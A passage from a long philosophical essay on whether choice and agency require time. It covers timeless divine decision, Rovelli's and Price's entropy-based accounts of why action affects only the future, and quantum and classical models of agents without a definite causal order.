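Stump and Kretzmann offer an example of an indivisible duration from ordinary experience. A mother hears her son yell for help as he flies off his skateboard. The yell takes a fraction of a second, which can be divided into shorter periods, but she doesn't hear him yell for help in any of them. Craig answers that only her experience is shown to be indivisible, and that the time it occupies can still be divided. Stump and Kretzmann need God's existence, not just God's experience, to have an indivisible duration.

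Craig can best make sense of their view by supposing that God lives in a second dimension of time, in which all of our history is present at each moment. But God's life would then contain one moment after another, which they deny. Craig concludes that "eternal present" and "atemporal duration" are metaphors for the permanence of God's existence.

Defenders of timeless choice can accept much of this criticism, because they need a chooser outside time, not one with a timeless duration. Craig himself says that an eternity like a point could still be permanent. His question of how God could sustain things now without existing now is harder for them to answer. Craig thinks that God can create things here without being here, but that time is different from space because "now" picks out a moment that really is present, and the present moment keeps changing.

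This objection depends on a disputed theory of time. On the rival B-theory, all times are equally real, and "now" refers to the speaker's position in time, much as "here" refers to the speaker's position in space. The comparison with space is then much better, and sustaining something now without existing now seems no more puzzling than sustaining something here without being here. But removing this objection doesn't explain how a timeless being could cause an event in time, just as denying that God is in space doesn't explain how God could move a stone.

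Aquinas tried to protect God's timelessness by claiming that the world is really related to God, but God is not really related to the world. In a roughly similar way, a man becomes shorter than his daughter when she grows, although nothing happens to him. Craig finds the claim very hard to accept for creation, because causing something looks like a clear case of being really related to it. Unlike the father, who doesn't make his daughter taller, God is supposed to make the world exist.

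### Does deciding take time?

Pike's argument is about the effects of a choice, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another about the choice itself. A person remembers, anticipates, deliberates, decides and intends. If all these activities require time, nothing timeless can be a person. Defenders of timelessness reply that a person may need only the capacity for such activities, or that some of them could have timeless versions.

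Deliberating seems to need time more clearly than acting for a reason does. To deliberate is to consider reasons before reaching a conclusion, so it is hard to see how anyone could deliberate outside time. But a being that knew everything wouldn't need to deliberate, and people often act for reasons without deliberating. Someone who catches a falling glass does so to save it, without first considering the alternatives.

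Intending is a better candidate because it is a state rather than a process. A parent may intend to feed her child tomorrow without ever having decided to. Her intention has a history, since she became a parent and learned that children need food. But it seems to be an intention because of its connection with her reasons and behaviour, not because of when it began. A reason can also explain an intention without coming before it, just as the harm that makes an act evil doesn't have to come before the evil.

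If deciding means settling a question that was previously open, then whoever decides must first be undecided. A timeless being could not be undecided and then decided, so it could have intentions but never make a decision. On a less demanding view, to decide is to intend something for a reason when one could have intended something else, which doesn't require being undecided first.

On the less demanding view, a timeless choice resembles choosing a complete strategy. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *God and Time*, a timeless God hears and answers a prayer in a single timeless moment. God might, for example, will that the sea be calm if a sailor prays and rough if he doesn't. The answer would then depend on the prayer, as the cook's omelette depends on the sixth egg, but God wouldn't have to wait for the sailor to pray.

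But a strategy normally needs someone to carry it out. The cook has to look in the saucer, and the driver has to turn the wheel at a junction. A timeless being has no later time at which to act, so its intention would have to produce the calm sea directly, which is the kind of causation Pike considers impossible. Broad's objection that nothing without a date can determine when an event begins is also relevant. A defender can answer that the date is part of what God intends, since intending a lake for Tuesday differs from intending one for Wednesday. This would explain why the lake appears on Tuesday, if a timeless intention can cause anything in time.

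It is also unclear what "could have intended something else" means outside time. We normally think a person could have done otherwise because more than one option was open to her until she decided. A timeless being has no period before its decision, so "could have" would have to mean only that it has a different intention in another possible world. That is too weak to make the intention a choice, because a pebble that weighs 20 grams could have weighed 21 without choosing its weight. For the intention to be a choice, the being's reasons would have to explain it in a way that nothing explains the pebble's weight.

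Savage's table doesn't settle whether a choice can be made outside time. It lists the alternatives as rows and represents a choice as selecting one, but it doesn't define what makes a selection a choice. If deciding means settling an open question, nothing could decide outside time, although people in time can choose among plans that have no dates. A timeless decision could be possible if deciding requires only an intention held for a reason, with real alternatives. Anyone who holds this view would still have to explain how such a decision could affect events in time.

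## Whether agency needs a direction of time

A person who drops a stone into a pond makes ripples afterwards, never beforehand. All actions seem to affect the future but not the past. The basic laws of physics, however, treat the two directions almost alike. Ebtekar explains in *Information dynamics and the arrow of time* (2021) that a film of any physical process still obeys the laws when it runs backwards, provided each particle in the reversed film counts as the mirror image of its antiparticle. Hutter's loop doesn't explain why actions affect only the future, because it requires every signal to depend only on earlier signals. If the laws don't explain it either, the explanation must lie in agents or their surroundings.

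### Agents as gaps in a description

In *Agency in Physics*, Rovelli (2020) begins with how physicists use the word "agent", which he takes to mean a system whose physical links to other events we ignore in a given description. For example, a textbook may state that if someone compresses a gas, its temperature rises. Wind that pushes a mass of air down a mountainside also compresses and warms it, so the compression doesn't require a person. We can call either the person or the wind an agent because we are describing the gas and have left out whatever caused the push.

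People ignore these links for different reasons. An astronomer who studies the moon's surface may not care where a meteorite came from. An engineer could reconstruct why a computer opened a door, but may not need to. Nobody could reconstruct everything that led a person to open the door, because the processes in her brain are too complex. Rovelli calls the person an "independent agent", and this is the case he most wants to explain.

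Rovelli first considers a collision between two balls, in which the laws provide no direction of time. Suppose one ball rolls north until another hits it, then rolls east. We say the collision changed its later motion. But someone who took the later motion as given could say that without the collision the ball would have been rolling east all along, so the collision changed its earlier motion. Both descriptions fit the laws. We prefer the first because we remember the past and can't influence it, so we treat it as fixed. Rovelli accepts that the direction in this case comes from us.

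He thinks we shouldn't stop there, because then "we have simply displaced the problem". We are physical systems too, so physics should explain why we can influence only the future.

### Choices as branches

Rovelli's explanation relies on entropy, which measures how many microscopic arrangements of a system's particles look the same on a large scale. Milk mixed into coffee has a higher entropy than milk floating on top, because far more arrangements look mixed. Entropy grows towards the future because it was very low in the distant past, an assumption called the past hypothesis. Rovelli argues that physics has no other source of direction in time, so the direction of agency must also come from entropy.

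On his account, a choice is a point at which the large-scale history of the world branches into N possible continuations. This is compatible with strict determinism, because many microscopic arrangements fit the same large-scale history, and tiny differences between them can grow into large ones. A walker approaching a fork in the path may look the same whether she is about to go left or right, even if the details of her brain already determine which way she will go.

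Unpredictability alone doesn't give this branching a direction. Suppose a speck of dust is in still water at a uniform temperature, and molecules knock it between the eight hollows of a tray. Someone who sees which hollow it is in now can't tell where it will be tomorrow or where it was yesterday. Its history branches towards both the past and the future, whereas an agent's branches only towards the future.

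### A warm agent in a cool world

To show how entropy could make the difference, Rovelli describes a warm body, the agent, and a cooler world made of N similar parts. The agent touches the world only occasionally and loses little heat each time, so it stays warm for many contacts. Between contacts, the world's parts have time to even out their temperatures.

At each contact, the agent touches one part at random. Heat is much more likely to flow from the warm body to the cool one than the reverse, so the touched part becomes briefly warmer than the rest. Before the contact all the parts had the same energy, and afterwards any of the N parts could be the warm one. The large-scale history has branched towards the future, which is Rovelli's condition for a choice.

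Selecting one of N options produces log₂ N bits of information. Rovelli holds that producing these bits requires a rise in entropy, though his only argument for this step is that information has to come from somewhere. The amount of heat that flows then sets the limit on N. The agent has temperature T₁ and heat capacity C, which is the heat it loses for each degree it cools. The world has temperature T₂, the average time between contacts is t, and the agent takes time τ to cool.

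1. In one contact, the agent loses a fraction t/τ of its temperature, so it gives up heat Q = C × T₁ × t/τ.
2. The agent's entropy falls by Q/T₁ and the world's rises by Q/T₂. The world is cooler, so its gain is larger, and total entropy rises by Q/T₂ − Q/T₁ = C × (t/τ) × (T₁ − T₂)/T₂.
3. One bit corresponds to an entropy of k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. A choice among N options therefore costs k ln N.
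4. The rise in entropy must exceed this cost, so N < exp[(C/k) × (t/τ) × (T₁ − T₂)/T₂].

Rovelli's own formula has 2 in place of e because he sets k to 1 and doesn't convert bits into units of entropy. This makes his limit slightly stricter. In both versions, if the agent and the world have the same temperature, the limit falls to 1 and the agent has no alternatives to choose between.

Suppose there are eight options, the agent is at 310 K (about body temperature) and the world is at 300 K (a hot day):

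| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Information produced | log₂ 8 | 3 bits |
| Entropy required | k ln 8 | 2.9 × 10⁻²³ J/K |
| Entropy gained per joule of heat | 1/300 − 1/310 | 1.08 × 10⁻⁴ J/K |
| Heat required | 2.9 × 10⁻²³ ÷ 1.08 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ J |

This is slightly less than the energy of a single photon of red light. If the agent interacts with the world once a second and takes 1,000 seconds to cool, it needs a heat capacity of about 8.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ J/K, that of a cube of water six nanometres wide. By the same formula, a cube of water one micrometre wide, the size of a bacterium, would be enough for a choice among a number of options with over four million digits. Rovelli's first step is rough, since a body's rate of cooling depends on how much warmer it is than its surroundings. Correcting it would make the smaller cube about three times as wide, but the limit would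 still hardly restrict anything as large as a cell. The important result is that some difference in temperature is necessary.

### Hot stones and chess computers

The model does not require the agent to have a goal. A hot stone that tumbled among cold ones, touching one at a time, would satisfy the model. Its path might be unpredictable, and the effect of its heat would last for a while, but few people would say that it chose which stones to warm.

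A chess computer poses the opposite problem. It compares moves and plays the one most likely to win, which looks much more like choosing. But its program and the position on the board already determine its move, so the large-scale history doesn't branch. Rovelli accepts that such a computer produces no entropy in choosing. It still gives off heat, but the choice doesn't require it. His model therefore applies to the stone, which has no goal, but not to the computer.

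Ebtekar objects that Rovelli treats choice as randomness. On Ebtekar's account, an agent chooses when it works out what would follow from each of several options and carries out the one it prefers, whether or not anyone could have predicted the result. This account fits ordinary judgements better, since a shopper who always buys the cheaper of two identical tickets is predictable and still makes a choice. Rovelli's model explains how something can make an unpredictable difference to the future but not to the past. Agency requires more than that, and it may not require unpredictability.

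In *A minimalist account of agency in physics*, Barzegar, Margoni and Oriti (2023) define an agent as a system that processes information, models its environment and uses the model in later interactions. The model can be as simple as sorting inputs into categories. They call Rovelli's notion "weak" because they think it covers every physical system that interacts with another, in which case "agent" adds nothing to "interacting system". The hot stone doesn't meet their definition because it doesn't sort anything or use the results. The chess computer does, because it represents the position on the board and uses this to choose a move.

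One account they consider close to their own is the physicist James Hartle's description of an information gathering and utilizing system. The system stores snapshots of its surroundings in a row of memory registers. Each new snapshot goes into the first register, the older ones move along by one, and the system erases the oldest. It builds a model of the world from these snapshots, then uses the model and the latest snapshot to predict what will happen and act. The system has a clear direction in time because its memory contains earlier snapshots and never later ones.

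Barzegar and colleagues' own definition of agency may not require a physical direction of time. They admit that even a single electron could count as an agent if it could categorize its surroundings using its position and spin, although they find this counterintuitive. A lone electron has no entropy gradient, and its earlier states are no better a guide to its later states than the reverse. If it were an agent, agency would not need a physical direction of time. More plausibly, the electron isn't an agent, because using information involves more than a correlation between one state and the next.

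### Price on deliberation

In *Causal Perspectivalism* (2005), Price argues that causal concepts depend on the situation of an agent who deliberates, and that this explains why causation has a direction in time. The argument builds on his and Menzies's idea that a cause is a means by which a free agent could bring about its effect.

Price, in *The practical arrow*, illustrates this with doughnuts. Suppose people who grow up in Berlin crave doughnuts as adults and other people don't. As with the barometer, we can find out which is the cause by imagining someone deliberately producing each one. If parents decide to raise a child in Berlin, the craving still follows, but if an experimenter induces the craving in an adult, it is no longer a sign of a Berlin childhood.

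Price's explanation of the direction depends on when the decision happens. A decision breaks the links between the action it produces and events on the same side of the action as the decision. Because we deliberate before we act, those events are in the past. The action's links with later events survive, and we regard those later events as things we can affect. A creature that deliberated after acting would presumably think it could affect what we call the past.

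Someone who only observes a choice can treat the same correlation as evidence about the past. In another of Price's examples, an angel who watches a Berliner choose a doughnut may reasonably conclude that she grew up in Berlin. But it would make no sense for the Berliner to choose a doughnut in order to have grown up there, even if she had forgotten where she grew up.

On Price's view, our inability to affect the past is an objective truth about how things are from our perspective, rather than an illusion or an absolute truth about the world (*A Neglected Route to Realism About Quantum Mechanics*). According to *Lapsing Quickly into Fatalism* (2021), this view conflicts with John Bell's wish to include a direction of causation in the foundations of quantum theory without mentioning people.

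### Has Price only moved the problem?

Rovelli's objection about moving the problem elsewhere applies here. If causes come before effects because agents deliberate before they act, we still need to explain why agents deliberate before they act. Rovelli (2022), in *How causation is rooted into thermodynamics*, adds that we can often find a direction of causation without considering deliberation.

His example is a stone that falls into a calm pond. To identify its effects, we ask what would have happened if it hadn't fallen. If we keep the pond's past the same, the water stays calm, which is unremarkable. If we keep its future the same, ripples spread from a point that nothing has hit, so the water must already have been moving in just the right way to produce them. The laws allow such a past, but it would be extraordinary, because undisturbed water settles down. We therefore keep the past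 fixed and count the ripples as the effect. The same reasoning applies to a meteorite that makes a crater on the moon, which involves no deliberation.

Price reports a similar case from the philosopher Michael Dummett, who imagined intelligent trees that can observe but never act, in a world where events run backwards. They see a sapling shrink into a pip, an apple form around it, and the apple roll along the ground and leap up to a branch. Dummett thought the trees would find it hard to explain these events by what came before, and would look to what came after. If so, an observer could discover a direction of explanation without being an agent.

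Rovelli agrees with Price that the concept of cause matters to us because we deliberate, and he accepts that when two balls collide, the direction of causation comes only from us. But he traces our own direction in time to entropy, because remembering and deciding both require an entropy gradient. On his view, entropy explains the direction of causation both through physical processes, such as those in the pond, and through the people who observe them.

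Price's best answer is to accept that entropy explains why agents are oriented toward the future, but to deny that we can therefore leave agents out of the account. Footprints on a beach are evidence that someone walked there, and someone's walking there is evidence that there will be footprints. Since each is evidence for the other, the evidence can't by itself explain why people walk in order to leave footprints but never do anything in order to have walked. Price and Weslake also point out that even if we called a later event the "cause" of an earlier one, we would still have to explain why nobody acts to bring about past events.

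Price separates an agent's direction in time from that of her surroundings by imagining people who act in a virtual world where entropy falls while it rises in their own. Suppose a player presses a key and sees ripples close in on a point in a simulated pond and throw out a stone. What she affects comes later for her but earlier in the pond's direction of time. This supports Price's claim that the direction of action follows the agent. But it doesn't refute Rovelli, since the player's brain and her computer both give off heat, and entropy in the real world still rises between the keypress and the picture.

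The objection that Price only moves the problem elsewhere would succeed if he left the agent's direction in time unexplained, but he doesn't. The remaining dispute is whether "nobody can affect the past" describes the large-scale world or the standpoint of those who act in it. On either reading, deliberating agents have a direction in time that comes from entropy.

### The statistics of the whole universe

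The philosophers David Albert and Barry Loewer developed a framework, the Mentaculus, that assigns a probability to every possible history of the universe. These probabilities follow from the laws of physics, together with the assumptions that the universe began in a particular state of low entropy and that every microscopic arrangement compatible with that state was equally probable. In *The Consequence Argument Meets the Mentaculus*, Loewer (2020) uses the framework to connect the directions of entropy, causation, knowledge and influence.

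To work out what would have happened if someone had acted differently, we change the act but keep the universe's low-entropy beginning. Loew (2017), in *The Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence*, explains that this beginning stays fixed because Albert treats the past hypothesis, which says the universe began in a low-entropy state, as a fundamental law. If a woman on a beach had turned left instead of right, her footprints would be somewhere else tomorrow. But photographs, memories and other traces of yesterday would be the same, and given how the universe began, they make it overwhelmingly probable that yesterday was the same too. Ismael (2023), in *Reflections on the Asymmetry of Causation*, similarly argues that after a low-entropy start, the present large-scale state "screens off" correlations with the past, meaning that they disappear once we account for that state.

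This account doesn't require choices to be unpredictable or to dissipate heat, so it covers the chess computer as easily as the walker. It also seems to avoid Price's appeal to the agent's standpoint, but it may imply that people can influence the past. Suppose every trace of a woman's childhood has vanished except her taste for a certain doughnut. Her choosing one may then raise the probability that she grew up in Berlin, even given everything else about the present and the beginning of the universe. If influence consists of raising a probability in this way, she can influence where she grew up. Critics have raised similar objections to Albert, who replies that nobody could verify that such influence had occurred. Price can reply more satisfyingly that if she chose the doughnut in order to have grown up in Berlin, her choice would no longer be a reliable sign that she did.

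Ebtekar supports Albert and Loewer's general approach but shows that a rise in entropy is not enough. Suppose two isolated boxes each have an entropy of 10 bits and carry no information about each other, so their joint entropy is 20 bits. Later each has 12 bits, but they share 4 bits of information, so the joint entropy is 12 + 12 − 4 = 20. The second law of thermodynamics, which forbids entropy to fall, allows this change because neither box's entropy nor the joint entropy has fallen. Yet the boxes now contain information about each other without ever having interacted. If this could happen, a camera might contain a picture of a party it had never been near. Ebtekar rules it out by adding a condition on how the universe began, under which separate systems share information only because of something in their past. This objection applies less to Rovelli than it may seem to, because he uses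 "second law" broadly to include both a low-entropy past and the assumption that the universe is otherwise typical.

### How much direction an agent needs

The hidden coin shows why an order of events without a direction may not be enough. Suppose an agent's guess always matches the coin, and we know that the guess and the coin's state are adjacent in time but not which came first. The agent may have seen the coin and guessed accordingly, or it may have named a side and then turned the coin to match. A direction of time distinguishes observing from controlling here. Garrabrant's tables can distinguish them without a direction of time, but only because the tables also list what the agent could have done.

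A direction of time is harder to avoid for physical agents. An agent that learns needs memories, and one that acts needs effects that last. Rovelli argues that neither is possible when everything is at the same temperature, because nothing could leave a mark that stood out from the random motion of the molecules. This is a good reason to think that agents who learn and then act can't exist without an entropy gradient, and so without a direction of time, although Savage's definition of an act doesn't include either.

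That direction of time may belong to the agent alone. *Physical grounds for causal perspectivalism* (2020) describes a machine that acts at random and learns how its actions affect what its sensors record. The paper concedes that the machine is too simple to explain the will, but speculates that no such agent could learn which way time runs in the universe as a whole. The agent only needs its actions to come before the results it learns from.

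## Whether agents need a shared order of events

Agents don't need a single order for all their actions, although some activities, such as a game of chess by post, have one. Light takes at least three minutes to travel between Earth and Mars. If a person on each planet presses a button, and their synchronized clocks show less than a minute between the two presses, neither press can influence the other. According to relativity, observers who move differently may then disagree about which press came first, but both people would still count as agents.

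Relativity ordinarily still gives events a partial order. One event comes before another if the first could influence the second, and two different events can't each come before the other. Some physicists have developed models of agents who lack even this partial order.

### Two closed laboratories

In *Quantum correlations with no causal order*, Oreshkov, Costa and Brukner (2011) imagine two experimenters, Alice and Bob, in separate laboratories. In each run of the experiment, each laboratory opens once to let a particle in and once to let it out. In between, the laboratory stays closed and the experimenter does whatever he or she likes to the particle. Quantum theory describes everything inside each laboratory, and Alice and Bob are each certain of the order of events in their own. But the model doesn't specify who acts first, or even that both laboratories are in a single spacetime.

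If events have an order, messages between Alice and Bob can travel in only one direction per run. Suppose Alice can send Bob a message. It can reach him only through the particle that enters his laboratory, so she must act before that particle arrives. Her own particle arrived before she acted, so nothing Bob does can affect it.

Oreshkov and colleagues turn this limit into a guessing game. After the particles arrive, Alice tosses one coin and Bob tosses two. If Bob's second coin lands heads, Alice has to guess his first coin, and if it lands tails, he has to guess hers. If Alice acts first, she can send Bob her result, so he always guesses correctly, but she has no information about his coin and is right only half the time. They succeed in 75% of runs on average. If Bob acts first, the roles are swapped and the average is the same. Choosing the order at random doesn't help, because neither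 order does better than 75%. Bob can't arrange the order to suit whoever has to guess, because he tosses the second coin only after his particle has arrived.

Oreshkov and colleagues then drop the assumption of an order. They require only that quantum theory holds in each laboratory, and that the probabilities of the possible results add up to 1 whatever Alice and Bob decide to do. A mathematical object called a process matrix describes how the laboratories are connected. Many process matrices describe familiar arrangements, such as a cable from Alice to Bob, but one that Oreshkov and colleagues found is not a mixture of any such arrangements. With this process, Bob selects the direction of communication by how he measures his particle. If he measures its spin along one axis, Alice's result reaches him through a noisy channel. If he measures along another axis and adjusts the particle he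 sends out accordingly, his result reaches her through an equally noisy channel. Either way, the guess is right with probability (2 + √2)/4, or about 85%:

| | Alice's guesses that are right | Bob's guesses that are right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice acts first | 50% | 100% | 75% |
| Bob acts first | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| Neither can reach the other | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| No definite order | 85% | 85% | 85% |

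If Alice and Bob achieved 85%, at least one of three assumptions would have to be false: that the events have an order, that the coins are free of outside influence, and that the laboratories are closed. According to Oreshkov and colleagues, the noise in the channels prevents the contradictions that usually arise when information travels into the past.

They also proved that two parties always have a definite order if quantum effects play no part, and suggested that the order we observe might emerge as those effects fade. This led to a conjecture that any number of parties would have a definite order without quantum effects, but *Nonclassicality in correlations without causal order* (2023) recounts that this turned out to be false for three.

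### Three bits and nobody last

The counterexample needs only ordinary bits. Wechs, Branciard and Oreshkov (2023), in *Existence of processes violating causal inequalities on time-delocalised subsystems*, describe a version that they credit to Araújo and Feix. Alice, Bob and Charlie each receive one bit and send one bit, according to these rules:

- Alice receives 1 if Bob sends 0 and Charlie sends 1. Otherwise she receives 0.
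- Bob receives 1 if Charlie sends 0 and Alice sends 1. Otherwise he receives 0.
- Charlie receives 1 if Alice sends 0 and Bob sends 1. Otherwise he receives 0.

Each of the three people receives a bit that depends on what the other two send, which may in turn depend on what they receive. This circular dependence does not lead to a contradiction, although it seems as if it should. Each person can choose among four local rules: always send 0, always send 1, copy the bit received, or reverse it.

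Suppose Alice, Bob and Charlie each send the bit they receive. If Alice received 1, then Charlie sent 1, so he also received 1, which requires Alice to have sent 0. But Alice sends what she receives, so she would have sent 1. This contradiction means she received 0, and by the same reasoning so did Bob and Charlie. All three then send 0, which is consistent because the process returns 0 to everyone when everyone sends 0.

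Now suppose all three reverse. If Alice received 1, then Bob sent 0 and Charlie sent 1. Bob reverses, so he must have received 1, which requires Charlie to have sent 0. This is another contradiction, so all three receive 0 and send 1. A third case mixes the rules:

| Alice | Bob | Charlie | Bits received | Bits sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| copies | copies | copies | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| reverses | reverses | reverses | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
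| reverses | copies | copies | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |

Each of the 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations of local rules has exactly one consistent outcome, so all three people can choose freely without creating a paradox.

No definite order could produce this pattern. In *Trading causal order for locality* (2022), a definite order may still vary between runs. Chance may determine who acts first, and what that person does may determine the order of the other two. But in any given run at least one person has nobody after them, and changing only that person's bit can't alter what the others receive. Start with a run in which everyone sends 0 and everyone receives 0. If only Alice changes her bit to 1, Bob receives 1. If only Bob changes his, Charlie receives 1, and if only Charlie changes his, Alice does. Each person's change alters what someone else receives, so nobody is last. Wechs and colleagues use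 an inequality that expresses the same idea in probabilities. With a definite order, a certain quantity can't fall below 0, but in this process it equals −1.

Each person's bit sets the one direction in which the other two can communicate. When Bob sends 0, Alice receives Charlie's bit, and Charlie receives 0 whatever Alice sends. When Bob sends 1, Alice receives 0 whatever Charlie sends, and Charlie receives the opposite of Alice's bit. But the bit Bob sends may itself depend on the bits Alice and Charlie send.

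The three-bit process can also be written as one of Garrabrant's tables of options. If the rows are Alice's four local rules and the columns are the sixteen pairs of rules for Bob and Charlie, every cell contains exactly one world. The order of play prevented contradictions in the digit game's table, but the three-bit process shows that a table can avoid them without any overall order of play.

### Time loops with freedom of choice

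One or two parties can't do this with ordinary bits. *The space of logically consistent classical processes without causal order* (Baumeler and Wolf, 2015) considers one person who receives exactly the bit she sends. This creates the same problem as removing the order of signals from Hutter's loop. Two outcomes are possible if she copies the bit she receives, and none if she reverses it, as in the story of the time traveller who kills her own grandfather. A lone agent must therefore receive a bit that doesn't depend on what she sends.

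Some solutions to the equations of general relativity contain closed time-like curves, paths through spacetime along which an object could meet its past self. Nobody knows whether any exist in our universe. In early studies, physicists considered a billiard ball that enters a wormhole, comes out in the past and knocks its younger self off course, so that it never enters. Those who looked for a consistent history found one in every case they studied. For example, the ball may come out at a slightly different angle and gently knock its younger self into the wormhole at the angle that leads to this same collision.

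*Reversible time travel with freedom of choice* (Baumeler, Costa and colleagues, 2017) extends the question to experimenters. It considers several regions of spacetime that contain no loops but may lie on one. An experimenter in each region receives something, performs any operation on it and sends out the result. The paper requires every choice of operations to have a consistent outcome, and proves that there is then only one. With two regions, influence can run only one way, so the experimenters could never discover that they were on a loop. With three, a version of the bit process puts each region in both the past and the future of the other two, and the experimenters could confirm this by exchanging messages.

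Tobar and Costa (2020), in *Reversible dynamics with closed time-like curves and freedom of choice*, extend the result to any number of regions. If all but two experimenters fix what they send out, influence between the remaining two can run only one way. With four regions there are several kinds of loop, and some don't reduce to the three-region case. An experimenter can't send a message to her own past in any of them.

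These results move the restriction from the agents to their surroundings. The experimenters can do anything because the model excludes every process in which some choice would lead to a contradiction, such as one that returns a lone agent's own bit. This doesn't make the agents less free than ordinary people. The laws of physics already restrict what happens between people, for example by preventing signals from travelling faster than light, and we don't regard this as a restriction on what anyone can decide. A better objection to these results is that nobody has derived the three-region process from a particular spacetime with loops. Baumeler and colleagues admit that the geometry of spacetime might impose further restrictions.

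Some processes avoid contradiction only because their probabilities are exactly balanced. Suppose Alice receives Charlie's bit, Bob receives Alice's and Charlie receives Bob's, and a fair coin determines whether all three bits arrive unchanged or reversed. If each of them sends on the bit they receive, there are two consistent outcomes when the bits arrive unchanged and none when they arrive reversed. The average number of consistent outcomes is one, so the probabilities add up to 1. If the bits arrived unchanged 60% of the time, the probabilities would add up to 1.2, which is impossible. Baumeler and Wolf regard such finely balanced mixtures as unnatural. The process with the three railway switches doesn't depend on such a balance.

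### Which comes first, free choice or order?

The guessing game requires free choices, which Oreshkov and colleagues define using an order of events. They call a coin free if its result is correlated only with events in its future. This definition is sensible for testing whether there is a definite order, because the test assumes one and looks for a contradiction. But it can't apply to agents who don't share an order, since nothing would then determine which events are in a choice's future.

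Baumeler and Wolf reverse the definition. They take free choice for granted and say that an event is in the future of a choice if the choice was free and the event is correlated with it. In this sense Alice and Bob are in each other's future, which means only that each can influence the other. Menzies and Price's account of causation is similar, because it also explains what depends on what by considering what free agents could bring about.

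Baumeler and Wolf's definition suits the three-bit process better, but it relies on an unexplained notion of freedom. The mathematics requires only that any local rule can be combined with any others. A random device could make the choices as well as a person could, as with the loose spring in the barometer. So the process shows that independent choices don't need a shared order, which isn't enough to show that order depends on agency.

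### Grinbaum's agents

These models assume that there are two or three agents and that particular bits belong to each. Alexei Grinbaum questions this in *Agency under indefinite causality*. Unlike QBists, who leave the agent undefined, he thinks physics should define agents. He starts with a collection of data, divided into inputs and outputs, and a mathematical structure that relates all of them at once. The structure doesn't determine the order of the data or which agent they belong to. An agent is a group of inputs and outputs that we collect under one name, such as "Alice".

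A grouping qualifies only if the relations between its groups don't lead to contradictions and each group contains both inputs and outputs, identifiable as records from repeated runs of the same experiment. Grinbaum calls someone who only prepares a particle at the start, or only measures it at the end, a "deficient" observer. He names his view operational eternalism, after eternalism, the view that past, present and future events are equally real.

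Whether someone is an agent can depend on whose perspective we take. Grinbaum illustrates this with the quantum switch, in which a particle passes through Alice's and Bob's laboratories in an order controlled by a second particle. In one state, the second particle sends the first to Alice and then to Bob, and in another state to Bob and then to Alice. Quantum theory allows the second particle to be in a superposition of these states, which makes the order indefinite. If we describe the experiment so that Alice acts at one definite time, Bob's single operation is spread over two times, one before hers and one after. The reverse holds if we give Bob a definite time instead.

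Grinbaum concludes that Alice and Bob may not qualify as agents from each other's perspectives, although both are agents in the overall structure. He calls two agents "friends" if each can describe the other's operations as happening at definite times. Agents who aren't friends can't place their records in a common order and compare them.

The conclusion depends on requiring an agent to act at a definite time in the description of whoever is judging. Alice has little reason to accept this requirement, because she can work out that Bob acts exactly once in another, equally good description. Grinbaum could answer that no description that keeps Alice's own order of events gives Bob a definite time. That is true, but Alice and Bob could lack a shared order of events and both still be agents. Grinbaum also requires very little of an agent. He says it need not have consciousness or the capacity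 to will an action, so a thermostat with a record of its readings and settings could qualify.

Grinbaum's account is more persuasive about how agents and order depend on each other. No ordinary circuit, in which operations follow one another in time, can reproduce the three-bit process with only Alice, Bob and Charlie as agents. But physicists can describe a circuit for it if they add two parties, one in everyone's past and one in everyone's future. The five-party version no longer violates the inequalities that a definite order implies, though its order may still be indefinite in the weaker sense of the quantum switch. Evidence that events lack a definite order can therefore disappear when the same data are divided among different agents, which is why Grinbaum endorses the claim that "the observer is the servant of causality".

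### What can happen in ordinary spacetime

A process can be free of contradictions and still be impossible in nature. Experimenters have built several versions of the quantum switch, but physicists disagree about whether these show an indefinite order, because standard quantum theory describes each experiment as a sequence of events in ordinary time. The switch alone can't beat limits like the 75% in the guessing game. Grinbaum notes that the known two-party processes that do beat such limits can't arise, under the usual assumptions, from the reversible evolution of a larger quantum system.

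Wechs and colleagues show how the three-bit process can arise in this way from an ordinary circuit, with no need for quantum effects. The circuit first applies Charlie's operation, and the result determines whether Alice's or Bob's comes next. After both have taken place, the circuit may undo Charlie's operation and apply it again, depending on what Alice and Bob sent. Wechs and colleagues then describe the same circuit using "time-delocalised" variables, which don't belong to any one moment. Alice's input, for instance, is the bit at an earlier or a later point, depending on when her operation takes place. In these terms, each person's operation happens exactly once, and the bits follow the three rules.

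In Wechs and colleagues' account, Charlie's operation acts once on the variables they have identified, some of which have values that nothing carries at any single time. One objection is that Charlie acts more than once, since someone who can revise a letter after reading the replies can easily seem to have written both before and after everybody else. Wechs and colleagues answer that their assumptions define a closed laboratory as a condition on variables, not as a room that lasts through time.

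*Higher-order quantum processes respecting closed labs in a spacetime have quantum controlled causal order* (Salzger and Vilasini, 2026) applies the condition to events in spacetime instead. Each agent must act only once, and its input must arrive before its output leaves. It proves that any experiment that meets these conditions in an ordinary spacetime behaves like one in which the order is either fixed or controlled by the systems involved, as in the quantum switch. This excludes the three-bit process. The two results are compatible because the circuit in the earlier paper meets the weaker condition but not the stronger one.

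Salzger and Vilasini compare their condition to the precautions in tests of Bell's inequality, a limit on how far the results of separate measurements can agree without quantum effects. Exceeding that limit is not evidence of quantum effects if the two sides could have communicated. Similarly, people whose laboratories can open several times can win games like Alice and Bob's by sending messages both ways, even though every message has a definite place in time.

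Their condition is the right one for the question about agents. Wechs and colleagues say we should understand Alice, Bob and Charlie abstractly, as whoever controls the settings of the operations, and not as three laboratories that exist through time and exchange information. If an agent is instead someone who receives a bit, decides and sends a reply, the circuit doesn't show that three agents could be in one another's past and future. In earlier work, Salzger and Vilasini showed that even the quantum switch, once it takes place in spacetime, can be described using more finely divided operations that have a definite order.

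Their proof covers spacetimes without time loops and assumes the experiment doesn't disturb the spacetime around it. It therefore doesn't apply to time loops, or to conditions in which gravity itself shows quantum effects, where Oreshkov and colleagues speculated that processes without an order might occur. For now, the models refute the claim that the concept of several agents includes a shared order of events, but they don't show that agents without one could exist in our universe.

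### The order each agent keeps

All these agents still have a local time order. Alice receives something before she sends something, though the models don't specify how long she takes. Her time probably also has a physical direction. Baumeler and colleagues allow experimenters to erase information using a reservoir outside the model, and on the entropy account of time's direction, erasing information depends on an entropy gradient.

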